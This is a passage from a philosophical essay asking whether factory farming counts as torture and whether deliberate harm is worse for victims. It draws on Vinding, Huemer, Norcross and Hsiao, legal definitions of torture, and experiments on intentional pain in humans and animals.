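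Simon Knutsson and Mozaffar Qizilbash drop the assumption that every comparison has a precise answer. In Vinding's simplest illustration, it is true only to degree 0.01 that a pain is lexically worse than the next milder one. Over a hundred steps these small degrees can add up to 1, so agony can be fully lexically worse than discomfort without a sharp line anywhere. Vinding finds this approach more plausible than diminishing badness, and it fits how people compare similar pains. But it is less helpful to someone who has to choose. A rescuer who can save either ten animals from pain at level 90 or a hundred from pain at level 89 may not be able to decide between them from knowing that one outcome is "worse to degree 0.7".

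### Speed limits and other risks

People rarely know for certain whether what they do will cause or prevent agony. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that views with lexical priority can't handle this uncertainty. His main example is a legal system that must never knowingly punish the innocent, but speed limits raise the same problem. Suppose a council is setting the limit for a forest road where cars sometimes hit deer and leave them dying in agony. A lower limit would save some deer but make thousands of drivers slightly more bored. Huemer's argument leaves the council three options:

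- **Any risk of agony outweighs any amount of boredom.** The limit should then be walking pace, or the road should close.
- **Only certain agony outweighs it.** No trip is certain to hit a deer, so the priority never applies.
- **Only a risk above some level outweighs it.** If the level is 5 per cent, a driver may make a trip with a 4 per cent risk, and may make another one like it. But the two trips together carry a risk of nearly 8 per cent, so it is wrong to make both, even though each is permissible whether or not the driver makes the other.

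*Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* reports a related argument by Elliott Thornley, in which people choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which individual they will be. For each of them, the choice between a huge number of itches and one agony becomes a choice between a certain itch and a minute chance of agony. People accept such chances whenever they drive somewhere for fun.

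Huemer recommends giving every reason a finite weight and multiplying it by the probability that the reason applies. The weaker view can do this unchanged. A one-in-a-million chance of agony gets a millionth of the weight of certain agony, and enough boredom can outweigh that chance.

*Lexical priority to extreme suffering* (Vinding, 2022) keeps the priority but applies it to the expected amount of extreme suffering, meaning the amount in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. This avoids the puzzle about the two trips, because their expected amounts add up. But it comes close to implying that any risk of agony outweighs any amount of boredom, so Vinding has to show that the view wouldn't be absurdly demanding.

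He answers that preventing agony requires science, political cooperation and people who can sustain the effort, all of which depend on ordinary activities. Closing a road would also delay ambulances and vets, so it might not reduce extreme suffering at all. Giving extreme suffering lexical priority over mild suffering also doesn't imply giving it priority over everything else. A person could rank respect for rights or the prevention of early death just as high.

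Vinding also denies that people should ignore mild suffering. People who got used to ignoring it might start to ignore worse suffering too, and an animal that seems mildly uncomfortable may be in agony. These reasons are sensible, but they justify helping a bored horse mainly by the possible effect on extreme suffering. Most people would think the horse's boredom is reason enough to help. On Vinding's view, the boredom is a reason in itself, but it decides what to do only when the effects on extreme suffering are equal or completely unknown.

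Giving priority to the largest expected amount of extreme suffering can also favour animals that probably can't suffer extremely. Vinding imagines a choice between helping a billion small creatures, each with a 10 per cent chance of being able to suffer extremely, and a million larger ones, each with a 51 per cent chance. The expected number of creatures that can suffer extremely is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second, so the small creatures take priority, with an expected number nearly 200 times as large. He thinks this may support a focus on insects, but he warns against relying on such calculations alone, because the probabilities may be badly wrong.

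A person can reach similar priorities without believing in lexical priority. If badness rises steeply enough with intensity, one case of the worst suffering could be worse than all the mild pain that could ever physically exist. The 10^99 itches at the end of the chain would still outweigh the agony in theory, but that many itches could never exist.

### Whether animals can have a threshold based on consent

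A dog can't consent to having a broken leg set or to being bathed. If a lack of consent made suffering extreme, an unpleasant bath would count as extreme suffering. The reason for the lack of consent therefore matters. Cowart understood consent, and the pain was too bad for him to give it, whereas a dog doesn't understand consent, however mild its discomfort.

Vinding uses human judgements to set a level of intensity and then applies that level to animals. If an animal's pain feels as bad as pain that humans can't consent to, it is extreme. This is a reasonable way to extend the idea, but it turns a threshold based on consent into one based on intensity, which then has to be compared across species. The research group Rethink Priorities has concluded that there is as yet no good objective measure of how intense good and bad experiences are, though it thinks it unlikely that any species has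 only extraordinarily mild ones. The threshold may therefore make sense for a gazelle even if nobody can tell exactly when the gazelle's pain reaches it.

Behaviour could provide some evidence of how animals weigh suffering against benefits. Suppose a hungry rat will cross a floor that gives it weak shocks to reach food, but refuses once the shocks get stronger. The refusal suggests that the stronger shocks are worse for the rat than missing that meal. It doesn't show that no benefit could outweigh them, and the rat may not be able to consider a larger but later benefit. An animal that lives mostly in the present might refuse even moderate pain that a human would accept for a cure.

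Tomasik's essay *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* lists several components of suffering, including attempts to escape, thoughts such as "This is awful!" and plans to make the pain stop. An animal could try desperately to escape without such thoughts or plans. If extreme suffering requires judging that nothing could outweigh the pain, many animals may never suffer extremely. If that judgement is only how humans recognise a pain that is already bad enough, animals can feel the same pain without making the judgement. Vinding needs the second view, which is more plausible, since a human baby with severe burns can't make the judgement either.

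Pain that lasts raises a further problem. Vinding notes that a person may bear a constant pain for a while and then find it unbearable, even though it hasn't become more intense. A threshold based on consent can account for this change, but one based only on intensity can't. The difference may not matter for a gazelle that a baboon is eating, because the pain is probably intense enough to meet either threshold. It matters more for a caged hen whose feet hurt moderately for months, because a person in her place might eventually find the pain unbearable, and nobody knows whether the hen does too.

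## Whether factory farming counts as torture

Huemer writes in *The Conscience of a Human Being* that nearly all meat sold comes from farms whose conditions people would readily call torture if humans had to live in them. *The Conscience of an Omnivore*, a reply published with his essay, denies that eating meat is morally equivalent to setting fire to a kitten. It points out that people are outraged when someone tortures an animal, and that using animals for food is very different from being cruel for fun.

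People who call factory farming torture and people who deny that it is could both be right, because "torture" sometimes refers to how badly the victim suffers and sometimes to what the person causing the suffering is trying to do. The word matters because many people think torture is wrong whatever its benefits, but that a good enough reason can justify other painful treatment.

### How laws draw the line

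The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) sets out four main conditions for torture in Article 1:

- The act causes severe pain or suffering, physical or mental.
- Someone inflicts it intentionally on a person.
- It has a purpose such as obtaining information, punishing, intimidating or coercing someone, or its reason is some form of discrimination.
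- A public official does it, instigates it, consents to it or acquiesces in it.

Farming doesn't meet the definition in the UN Convention against Torture, because animals aren't persons in the Convention's sense and farmers are rarely officials. But the Convention has those requirements because it was written to bind states to protect human beings. Most people would call a kidnapper who burns his captive a torturer, even though he holds no office. The conditions about severity, intention and purpose are more useful for judging whether farming is torture.

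Article 16 covers cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture. The European Court of Human Rights has distinguished the two by the intensity of the suffering. In *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment* (2005), Manfred Nowak, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on torture, argues that the deciding factors are instead the purpose of the act and the powerlessness of the victim. If police beat a detainee with a truncheon to get a confession and cause severe pain, that is torture. Equally painful blows might be only cruel or inhuman treatment if police beat him on the way to his cell, and might be lawful if they used the truncheon to disperse a riot.

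A later rapporteur takes a similar position in the UN Human Rights Council's *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (2020), which deals mainly with psychological torture. On this account, a torturer need not want the victim to suffer, as long as severe suffering is a reasonably foreseeable result of what the torturer deliberately does. A victim is powerless if they are under someone else's control and can no longer resist or escape. Pain that starts out mild can become unbearable, as when guards force a prisoner to stand for hours.

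Much of this applies to farms. A caged hen is as powerless as any prisoner, and a farmer who castrates a piglet without anaesthetic can foresee that it will hurt. But the 2020 report also describes torture as using severe pain as "a vehicle for achieving a particular purpose". An interrogator needs the prisoner's pain to make him talk, whereas the farmer doesn't need the piglet to feel pain. So even if the definition covered animals and private individuals, most farming would probably fail the purpose condition. It would be closer to the inhuman treatment in Article 16, which governments must also prevent.

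The choice of test affects Huemer's comparison. Suppose a prison kept people in cells too narrow to turn around in, purely to save money. This could be torture under the European Court's test if the suffering were intense enough, but it might count only as inhuman treatment under Nowak's, because nobody is using the prisoners' suffering to achieve anything. Few people would find the prison much more acceptable for that reason.

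The U.S. Congress' *Preventing Animal Cruelty and Torture Act* (2019) has "torture" in its title, but the offence it creates is "animal crushing". A person commits it by purposely crushing, burning, drowning, suffocating or impaling a living mammal, bird, reptile or amphibian, or by purposely causing it serious bodily injury in some other way. The penalty is up to seven years in prison. The ban does not cover fish or invertebrates, and it applies only on certain federal territory or where the conduct involves or affects interstate or foreign commerce. The Act revised the U.S. Congress' *Animal Crush Video Prohibition Act of 2010* (2010), a law against videos of such acts. In that earlier law, Congress noted that every state already criminalised "intentional acts of extreme animal cruelty".

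The PACT Act exempts customary and normal farming practices, slaughter for food, hunting, fishing, pest control and scientific research, among other things. It also exempts unintentional conduct. Someone who scalds a chicken alive to enjoy its struggles could go to prison under the Act, but a slaughterhouse that does so accidentally commits no offence, even though the bird may suffer just as much.

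Castrating a piglet without anaesthetic is deliberate, but the farming exemption protects it where it is customary. The exemption depends on how common a practice is, not how much it hurts, so a painful practice becomes easier to defend as more farms adopt it. Human rights law is stricter. According to the 2020 report, prolonged solitary confinement can't count as a "lawful sanction" under the Convention even if a country's own laws permit it. The American exemptions, though good evidence of what Congress was willing to ban, are therefore poor evidence of what torture is.

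The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) governs experiments on vertebrates and on cephalopods such as octopuses. It allows experiments only for listed purposes, such as medical research, and Article 15 limits the suffering they may cause even for these purposes. The article bans a procedure only if the animal's pain, suffering or distress is severe, is likely to last a long time and can't be relieved, so it does not ban severe pain that is brief.

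A member state may provisionally allow a procedure that this limit bans, but only for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons. It must inform the European Commission, which then either authorises the measure for a set period or requires the state to revoke it. The Convention against Torture allows no comparable exception, even in war.

The directive's examples of severe procedures include inescapable electric shocks, long isolation of social animals such as dogs, and prolonged confinement in cages that severely restrict movement. A sow crate somewhat resembles such a cage. The directive lists castration as a moderate procedure, but only when it is done with a general anaesthetic and suitable pain relief. These classifications do not protect farmed pigs, because the directive excludes non-experimental farming.

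| Law | Role of intent | Role of intensity | Treatment of farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention against Torture | Essential, along with a purpose or discrimination | Suffering must be severe | Outside its scope |
| PACT Act | The person must act purposely | Injury must be serious | Exempts customary practices and slaughter |
| Directive 2010/63/EU, Article 15 | None beyond the scientific aim | Decisive, along with duration and whether relief is possible | Outside its scope |

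### Rollin on cruelty and its share of suffering

The philosopher Bernard Rollin argued that deliberate cruelty accounts for only a small part of the suffering that people cause animals. Laws against cruelty were not designed to deal with the rest. According to an article in The Christian Century, the traditional ethic behind them was meant to express concern about suffering caused by deviant and pointless acts, and to identify sadists who start with animals and may go on to hurt people. The people who burned the cat are obvious targets for such laws, but a company that cages a million hens to produce cheap eggs is not.

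In *Animal Rights as a Mainstream Phenomenon*, Rollin traces industrial farming in the United States to decent motives. After the Second World War, officials and agricultural scientists worried about how to feed the country and wanted food to be plentiful and cheap. Americans remembered the hunger of the Great Depression, the population was growing, cities were expected to spread over farmland, and many people who had left farms during the war didn't want to go back.

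This history is good evidence against the idea that sadists designed the system. It is weaker evidence about the motives of the people who run farms today, since someone can continue a practice out of indifference even if others began it for a good reason. Rollin also did not think that good motives made the results acceptable. Kipperman (2025), in *Overcoming Scientific Cruelty*, describes him as challenging society's whole treatment of animals and calling for an ethic that would give them a "life worth living".

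Whether Rollin was right that cruelty is only a small part of what people do to animals depends on how cruelty is defined, even if everyone agrees about what happens on farms. *Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework* reports that most definitions of animal abuse require a deliberate intention to cause harm. They therefore leave out standard farm practices such as cutting off pigs' tails without anaesthetic. Because farms hold so many animals, excluding these practices makes Rollin's claim very plausible. *Representing Animals*, however, counts any treatment that causes unnecessary suffering as cruelty, whether or not it is legal or socially accepted. If much of the suffering on farms is unnecessary, cruelty in this sense makes up a great deal of what people do to animals.

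One widely cited definition, by the psychologist Frank Ascione, also requires abuse to be "socially unacceptable". Ruth Harrison, an early campaigner against factory farming whom Open Philanthropy quotes, criticized this way of judging cruelty. She observed that people call it cruelty when one person is unkind to an animal, but condone it when many people are unkind for commercial reasons. A definition that depends on social acceptance can't be used to argue that an accepted practice is harmless.

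### Norcross's case of Fred

Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, asks whether people who buy factory-farmed meat behave any better than Fred, a man who torments puppies for the taste of chocolate. Since a car accident, Fred's body no longer makes "cocoamone", an imaginary hormone needed to enjoy chocolate. Puppies produce it in their brains if they suffer severely for long enough. Fred keeps 26 puppies in small wire cages in his basement, slices off their noses and paws with a hot knife, without anaesthetic, and butchers each one after 26 weeks. Each puppy supplies enough cocoamone for a week.

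At his trial, Fred explains that he gets no pleasure from the puppies' pain and would gladly use a painless method if there were one. Hardly anyone would accept this as an excuse. Norcross then looks for a difference between Fred and people who buy meat that would justify condemning only Fred.

Fred hurts the puppies himself, while shoppers leave the work to others, but he would be no better if he were squeamish and hired someone to do it. Huemer makes the same point about a president who hires soldiers to torture suspects. A shopper has less control than an employer, since she gives no instructions and the chicken is already dead when she buys it, but her money helps pay for the next chicken.

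Many shoppers don't know how farmed animals live, so Norcross limits his accusation to people who buy factory-farmed meat with full or partial knowledge of the animals' suffering. He adds that anyone who has read his article can no longer claim ignorance.

One objection is that no more puppies would suffer if Fred gave up chocolate, whereas the chicken industry is too big for one customer to affect. In the first of two replies, Norcross imagines a diner in Alabama who enjoys an extraordinary chocolate mousse and then learns that the coffee served with it contained cocoamone from tormented puppies. The cocoamone industry is also too big for one customer to affect, yet Norcross thinks no decent person would order a second helping. If so, helping to produce suffering can be wrong even when it makes no difference.

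His second reply is that one customer may have an effect after all. He supposes that each person who eats chicken eats 25 birds a year, and that the industry cuts production only when another 10,000 people give it up. Each of them then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one who triggers a cut of 250,000 birds a year:

(1 / 10,000) × 250,000 = 25

The expected reduction is the same as if the industry responded to every customer individually. Norcross says the figure of 10,000 is a guess and doesn't matter, because a larger threshold makes the chance of triggering a cut smaller but the cut itself bigger. The argument assumes people can't tell how close the next threshold is, and it leaves out prices. If some people stop buying chicken, it may become cheaper and others may buy more, so the expected reduction could be less than 25 birds, though the excuse would hold only if it were close to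 zero.

One objection is that Fred needs his puppies' pain, whereas pain on a farm is a foreseen but unintended side effect. Norcross answers that even the doctrine of double effect requires a good that outweighs the harm, and he doesn't think the pleasure of eating meat outweighs what the animals go through. He also changes the story so that cocoamone comes from a chemical reaction that occurs only when someone forces drain cleaner down a conscious puppy's throat. The agony is now a side effect, but Fred's behaviour seems just as bad.

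This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks farming is permissible because the suffering is unintended, but it is less decisive about whether farming is torture. In the original story, Fred uses pain to get what he wants, as an interrogator does. In the new version, he would be just as happy if the puppies felt nothing. Many people would still call him a torturer, which suggests that the everyday meaning of the word includes people who knowingly cause agony for a trivial benefit. Anyone who reserves the word for people who use pain as a tool needs another one for what Fred is doing, though it could be equally harsh.

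Some people object that puppies matter more than chickens and pigs. Norcross doubts that puppies have any morally relevant ability that all farm animals lack, and notes that Fred couldn't defend himself by choosing unusually stupid or disloyal puppies. People do feel more sympathy for dogs than for farm animals. Before the 2002 World Cup, several England footballers protested about the treatment of dogs and cats raised for food in South Korea, but not about English factory farms. If sympathy determined which animals matter morally, Fred's conduct would be acceptable in any country where people didn't care about puppies.

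Norcross's argument is therefore convincing about buying meat from farms where animals suffer about as much as Fred's puppies. But that comparison needs evidence, and its result will vary between farms and species. The puppies lose their noses and paws, which is worse than what happens to some farmed animals.

### Hsiao's defence of industrial farming

The philosopher Timothy Hsiao argues that industrial farming is not inherently cruel. Puryear, Bruers and Erdős (2017), in *On a Failed Defense of Factory Farming*, set out his reasoning and reply to it. In outline, Hsiao argues:

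1. An act is cruel only if it reveals a corrupt character or makes the person who does it more likely to mistreat humans.
2. Many workers can confine, castrate and slaughter animals without becoming more likely to mistreat humans.
3. Animals can't reason and so have no moral standing, which means that hurting them need not reveal a corrupt character.
4. So industrial farming is not inherently cruel, though it may be cruel when people whom it corrupts do the work.

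This is close to Kant's view of animals. Puryear and colleagues reply first that Hsiao has misunderstood cruelty. They imagine a man who thinks animals are mere machines and beats a stray dog with a baseball bat for amusement. To him it is like hitting a piñata, so it may not change his character, but it is obviously cruel. Another man wrongly believes that Christmas trees can feel pain and cuts them down anyway. This might well harden him towards other people, but it isn't cruel to the trees. Taking bribes can also corrupt someone without being cruel.

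They adopt Regan's distinction between two kinds of cruelty instead of Hsiao's definition. *Sadistic* cruelty means making someone suffer for the sake of the suffering. *Brutal* cruelty means causing great suffering with callous indifference to how bad it is.

Puryear and colleagues then concede Hsiao's conclusion that factory farming isn't inherently cruel. If it were the only way for humans to survive, workers might regret every injury and carry on because they had to, which would be neither sadistic nor brutal. But that conclusion shows very little, because tightening a vice isn't inherently cruel either, although it is cruel if someone's hand is in it and the person turning the handle doesn't care. Since people can now generally meet their nutritional needs without animal products, they conclude that factory farming "necessarily betrays an indifference" to suffering and is therefore brutal.

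The word "necessarily" goes too far. A farm worker may hate what she sees and stay because there is no other job nearby. A farmer who sincerely believes people need meat to be healthy is mistaken but not callous. The charge of brutality fits better when the people in charge know how much the animals suffer, could prevent it at a modest cost and choose not to.

Hsiao's remaining defence is that animal suffering doesn't matter in itself. He asks why harming an animal should be a moral matter if depriving a plant of water or an engine of oil is not. But plants and engines, as far as anyone knows, feel nothing. Starving an animal harms it in the same basic way as starving a human baby, who can't reason either. Puryear and colleagues also imagine a man alone on a desert island who tortures wild boars for fun. His character doesn't change and no other human will ever be affected, but what he does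 is still cruel.

### Abuse by workers and harm built into the system

Faunalytics' *Varieties Of Harm To Animals In Industrial Farming* summarises a philosophical essay that distinguishes individual abuse from "procedural harm" and "institutional oppression", which the essay describes as pervasive in industrial farming. When undercover footage shows a worker kicking a pig, the industry often replies that he broke the rules and that most farmers treat their animals well. This may be true, but it addresses only individual abuse.

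Dismissing abusive workers would not prevent some of the suffering on factory farms. A piglet castrated without anaesthetic suffers from the procedure itself, even if the worker is gentle and follows every instruction. A hen's lifelong confinement results from the design of the whole business, and no individual worker could end it by being kind.

The distinction helps with the question of torture in two ways. Some abuse by individuals is clearly torture, as when a worker burns a pig for fun, but that doesn't make the whole industry torture, any more than one sadistic nurse makes hospitals places of torture. The industry also can't clear itself by showing that it employs few sadists, because most of the suffering doesn't depend on them.

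The essay also claims that the system makes individual abuse virtually inevitable. If so, managers can foresee some of the abuse even when they forbid it, and they share responsibility if they do little to prevent it. But some abuse will probably occur in any large institution that gives people power over helpless individuals, even a good nursing home. The claim has more force if factory farms produce more abuse than other ways of keeping animals, for instance because workers have to handle huge numbers of frightened animals quickly.

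The 2020 UN report considers who has the intention required for torture in group persecution, where many people together cause severe suffering. It attributes that intention to everyone who knowingly and purposefully contributes to the outcome. Factory farming raises a similar problem because one company breeds the birds, another rears them and a third sells the meat. By the report's standard, dividing up the work would not excuse the executives who understand the whole process, but it might excuse a lorry driver who knows about only one part of it.

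### Which senses of "torture" fit

If torture means hurting a victim for the sake of causing pain, factory farming is not torture, although some workers do torture animals. If it means using severe pain as a tool, factory farming is still mostly not torture. An electric prod works by hurting the animal, but a single brief shock may not be severe, and most of the suffering on factory farms doesn't help the farmer.

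In a broader sense, torture means knowingly inflicting severe suffering on a captive without a good enough reason. Some standard farming practices are probably torture in this sense, and castration without anaesthetic is a strong candidate when pain relief is available and affordable. But not everything that happens on a factory farm is torture. A pig that is bored for most of the day may be wronged without being tortured at that moment, though months of close confinement could add up to severe suffering. Finding out how much of farmed animals' lives is that bad requires measurement.

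Someone who accepts only the narrower senses of torture can still condemn these practices as brutal, but can't automatically apply an absolute ban on torture to them. The broader sense already includes a judgement that the reason for the suffering isn't good enough. Anyone using it must therefore show that a farm practice is unjustified before calling it torture, and can't use the label as proof.

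People also use "torture" for the victim's experience alone, as when Nussbaum writes of a gazelle's "painful torture" by a tiger. The worst farm suffering can easily be torture in this sense, whatever the farmer intends. But the burned fawn's five days of pain can be too, so this sense can't support the claim that farms are worse than nature because farms torture animals.

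## Whether deliberate harm is worse for its victim

The burned cat might suffer more than the burned fawn, even if their burns are identical, because pain may be worse when someone means to cause it. If so, even people who think that only experience counts have to care about intentions.

### Shocks given on purpose

Gray and Wegner (2008), in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, tested this idea on humans. Each participant had a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. The partner seemed to choose whether the participant would next judge the pitch of tones or rate a one-millisecond electric shock to the wrist. In the intentional group, the partner chose the shock. In the unintentional group, the partner chose the tones, but participants knew that a computer would switch them to the shock without the partner's knowledge. Both groups saw on a screen which task was coming, so neither was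 surprised by the shock.

On a 7-point scale of discomfort, people rated the intentional shocks 3.62 on average and the unintentional ones 3.00. This difference is about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for this kind of experiment. But the analysis included only 43 people, and the true difference could plausibly be from almost nothing to more than a full point. The two groups had rated practice shocks from the computer about equally. After that, people in the unintentional group gradually got used to the shocks, while those in the intentional group didn't. If this pattern is real, malice adds more to the discomfort the longer pain goes on.

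Later results are mixed. Gray, in *The Power of Good Intentions*, repeated the comparison with 72 people and found a smaller gap, 4.48 against 4.23. Another group, who believed their partner was choosing shocks to win them lottery tickets, gave the lowest ratings, averaging 3.95. Across the groups, discomfort depended on whether people thought their partner had their interests at heart, not on whether they thought the shock was intended. So if dogs respond as people do, a vet who deliberately hurts a dog while setting its leg might cause less suffering than an accident would, provided the dog trusts the vet.

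In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2015) found that a partner's kindness made shocks feel milder, but a partner's meanness did not make them feel worse. Real participants had decided how to split 24 shocks between themselves and someone else. The 25 recipients rated six shocks about 0.6 points milder, on a 10-point scale, when a partner had taken the other 18 than when the number was set by chance. They rated 18 shocks no worse when a partner had given them that many than when the number was set by chance. Story and colleagues suggest that ratings had already levelled off at 18 shocks, so meanness could raise them little further.

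Other experimenters have varied how threatening the partner seems. In Peeters and Vlaeyen's *Feeling More Pain, Yet Showing Less* (2011), 67 people each received five shocks. Some believed this was the fewest their partner could give, some that the number was fixed, and some that it was the most allowed. A more threatening partner raised reported pain mainly among people who tend to catastrophize, or dwell on pain and feel helpless about it. In *The influence of social threat on pain, aggression and empathy* (2017), 71 women rated ten shocks as equally intense whether they thought their partner had chosen that number or was following a request, but they behaved more aggressively towards a partner they thought had chosen it.

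Karos, Meulders and colleagues did find a difference in *Hide your Pain*. The 32 women in their experiment rated shocks from a threatening partner at 6.18 out of 10 and shocks from a less threatening one at 5.71. But both partners gave ten shocks on purpose. One picked the maximum available and acted cold, while the other picked the minimum available and showed concern. The experiment therefore compares an unfriendly person with a friendly one, not deliberate pain with accidental pain. The women also gave their ratings aloud while the partner sat across the table, so a high number may have been partly a complaint. People do change what they report depending on their company. *The Social Modulation of Pain*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which participants reported less pain when someone was watching than when they were alone.

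Malice probably makes mild pain slightly worse for some people, though the evidence is thin. None of these experiments involved severe pain, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate from a half-point difference in shock ratings to the pain of being burned. Human torture victims may suffer a great deal from humiliation and from dread of what their captor will do next. But someone who is burning may be in too much pain to think about whether anyone set the fire deliberately.

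### Whether animals notice intentions

Malice could make an animal's pain worse in the same way only if the animal noticed something about what the person was trying to do. The main evidence comes from experiments in which a person either won't or can't hand over food. Call, Hare and colleagues first tried this with chimpanzees in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (2004). An experimenter passed fruit through a hole in a panel, then sometimes teased the chimpanzee by offering a piece and pulling it back. At other times she clumsily dropped the fruit or couldn't fit it through the hole.

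The chimpanzees got no fruit in any of the conditions, but they behaved differently. According to the summary in *Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023), they begged and protested more when the experimenter teased them than when the hole was too small, and they left sooner when she teased them than when she was clumsy. But neither measure clearly separated teasing from both kinds of failure. Capuchin monkeys, Tonkean macaques and three grey parrots have also reacted differently to teasing and failure. In *Unwilling or willing but unable* (Trösch, Bertin and colleagues, 2020), 21 horses distinguished a teasing person from a clumsy one.

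*Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (Schünemann, Keller and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 51 dogs could walk around a partition to reach the withheld food. On average, a dog spent 43 per cent of its total waiting time in the teasing condition, 32 per cent in the clumsy one and 25 per cent when a barrier blocked the food. The dogs seem to have hesitated to take food that the person wanted to keep, but they may instead have been responding to her voice. The experimenter said "ha-ha!" when she teased, "oops!" when she dropped the food and "oh!" when the barrier stopped her, and pet dogs may have learned what such sounds usually mean for them.

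Völter and colleagues removed the sounds, told the experimenter to keep a neutral face and tested 96 dogs in two experiments. Dogs again stayed away longer, and sat or lay down more, when the person teased them than when she was clumsy. In the experiment that included a barrier, however, they stayed away longest when the barrier blocked the food, even though the person was trying to feed them. How long dogs stay away therefore seems to depend partly on how likely they are to get the food.

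Völter and colleagues also tested whether the dogs treated a person differently for having teased them. One person teased and another fumbled, and afterwards each dog could approach either of them. The dogs showed no preference, and didn't trust the fumbler's pointing more than the teaser's. An older study, *Young and juvenile chimpanzees reactions to intentional versus accidental and inadvertent actions* (Povinelli et al., 1998), compared deliberate and accidental acts that were equally bad for the chimpanzees, and similarly found no evidence that the chimpanzees told the two apart.

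More recently, The Royal Society's *Chimpanzees can be forgiving when wronged if they know it was unintentional* reported that chimpanzees reacted more harshly to a deliberate slight than to one the person couldn't avoid. But they made no allowance for a person who seemed not to know where the better snack was. They may be tracking what people are able to do, but not what people know.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, doubt that more experiments of this kind could show that an animal understands intentions. An animal that has learned which movements come before which results will behave like one that reads minds. This is a serious problem for psychologists, but it matters less here. If the way deliberate attackers move and sound makes an animal more afraid, it suffers more whether or not it understands their intentions.

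More importantly, these experiments tested how animals react when sausage and fruit are withheld, and did not measure pain. If a dog gives up on a stranger who teases it, that does not show that a kick hurts more than a fall.

If a hostile pursuer makes an animal's pain worse, a predator may make it worse too. A lion picks out a gazelle, chases it and doesn't stop when it struggles, and the gazelle can't know that the lion isn't a moral agent. Its pain could then be worse than that of a gazelle caught in a rockfall, although both animals' suffering is natural. Sorting suffering into inflicted and natural would therefore still not sort it by how bad it is for the animal.

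### Warning, control and escape

An attacker who means to hurt an animal usually holds it down or blocks its escape. Research on rats suggests that being unable to escape makes harm much worse for the victim, regardless of anyone's intent.

In experiments published between 1968 and 1972, the psychologist Jay Weiss wired pairs of rats into the same circuit so that both received identical shocks through their tails. One rat heard a tone shortly before each shock, while the other heard tones at times unrelated to the shocks. The rats without a useful warning developed far more stomach ulcers than the warned rats, which had few more than rats that received no shocks. One explanation is that the warned rats knew they were safe when there was no tone, whereas the others could never relax.

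Weiss also tested whether control over the shocks made a difference. One rat could stop or delay the shocks by turning a wheel, while its partner received the same shocks but had a wheel that did nothing. The partner developed more ulcers. But when turning the wheel also brought a brief extra shock, the rats with control fared worse than their partners.

Martin Seligman and Steven Maier reported something similar in dogs in 1967. Dogs that had been unable to stop a series of shocks often did not try to escape later ones, even when they only had to jump a low barrier. Dogs that had received the same shocks but could end them by pressing a panel usually escaped. Seligman and Maier first thought that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In 2016 they concluded instead that passivity is the default response to prolonged harm, and that animals have to learn that they have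 control.

The experimenters inflicted all of these shocks deliberately, so intention can't explain why some animals fared so much worse than others.

Ulcers and passivity aren't direct measures of suffering, and Maier and his colleagues later found that inescapable shock can make rats less sensitive to pain for a while. The animals' choices may be a better guide. In *Choice of longer or stronger signalled shock over shorter or weaker unsignalled shock* (1973), Pietro Badia and his colleagues let rats choose between shocks with a warning and shocks without one. The rats preferred the warned shocks even when these were longer or stronger, which suggests that not knowing when pain will come is bad enough that rats will accept more pain to avoid it.

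Human rights lawyers describe torture partly in terms of the victim's powerlessness, and this may be the part of their description that applies best to farms. A hen in a crowded cage can't get away from another hen that pecks her, and a sow in a crate can't move to a cooler spot. This makes their lives worse whether or not they know anything about the farmer's motives. A hen whose feet hurt all day also has no periods when she is safe from pain, although rats that receive brief shocks are an imperfect guide to her condition. But food and light come at regular times on many farms, so a caged animal may have a fairly predictable day and very little control over it.

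Some natural harms are just as inescapable. A deer can't shake off a lungworm, and a fawn can do nothing about its burns. Other wild animals have some control, at least for a time, because they can hide, fight or move away. A gazelle running from a cheetah has the kind of control that Weiss's helpless rats lacked, until the cheetah catches it. Someone who thinks torture is worse for its victims because they can't escape should therefore worry almost as much about parasites as about cages.

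### How observers judge deliberate harm

People judge a harm to be greater when they think it was deliberate, even if the intention doesn't change what the victim feels. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske described a company head whose bad investment cost the staff part of their pay. Some readers learned that he had done this on purpose, and others that he had made a mistake. The first group rated the harm as greater, although the staff lost the same amount in both versions. People also overestimated sums of money lost through deliberate harm, even when Ames and Fiske paid them to be accurate. They attributed the effect to a desire to blame someone, and warned that it could lead people to neglect equally damaging accidents.

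Judgements about punishment can match the damage even less closely. Participants in *When empathy leads to aggression* supported harsher punishment for someone who deliberately attacked an object than for someone who hurt a person by accident, with average scores of 37 and 21.

Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron found a related pattern in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991). In one of their stories, a tennis player wants his opponent to be ill for the next day's match, and knows that an ingredient in the restaurant's salad dressing will make him ill. The player either recommends the dressing or says nothing when his opponent orders it. His aim and the result are the same in both versions, yet many people judged him worse if he recommended it. They tended to think that his silence didn't cause the illness.

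Neither Ames and Fiske's finding nor the tennis story shows that the moral distinction between torture and natural suffering is just a bias. Ames and Fiske showed that people misjudge how much harm occurred, but defenders of the distinction needn't make that mistake, since their view doesn't require the cat to have suffered more than the fawn. The tennis story doesn't expose a mistake of fact, and calling its readers biased assumes that harmful acts and harmful omissions are equally wrong, which is what the two sides disagree about.

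These findings do weaken the common argument that an animal must have suffered more if its suffering is harder to think about. Someone who finds the burned cat harder to think about than the fawn may be feeling anger at the people who lit the fire. Likewise, when comparing a farm with a forest, people who already blame farmers may overestimate how much the hens suffer and may overlook an equal amount of suffering in the forest that is nobody's fault.

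### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether deliberate harm is worse for animals, researchers would have to give them the same mildly painful stimulus from different sources. Some dogs could get a routine injection from a person who had repeatedly teased them, others from a person who had only been clumsy, and others from a machine. Using vaccinations the dogs needed anyway would avoid adding pain for the experiment.

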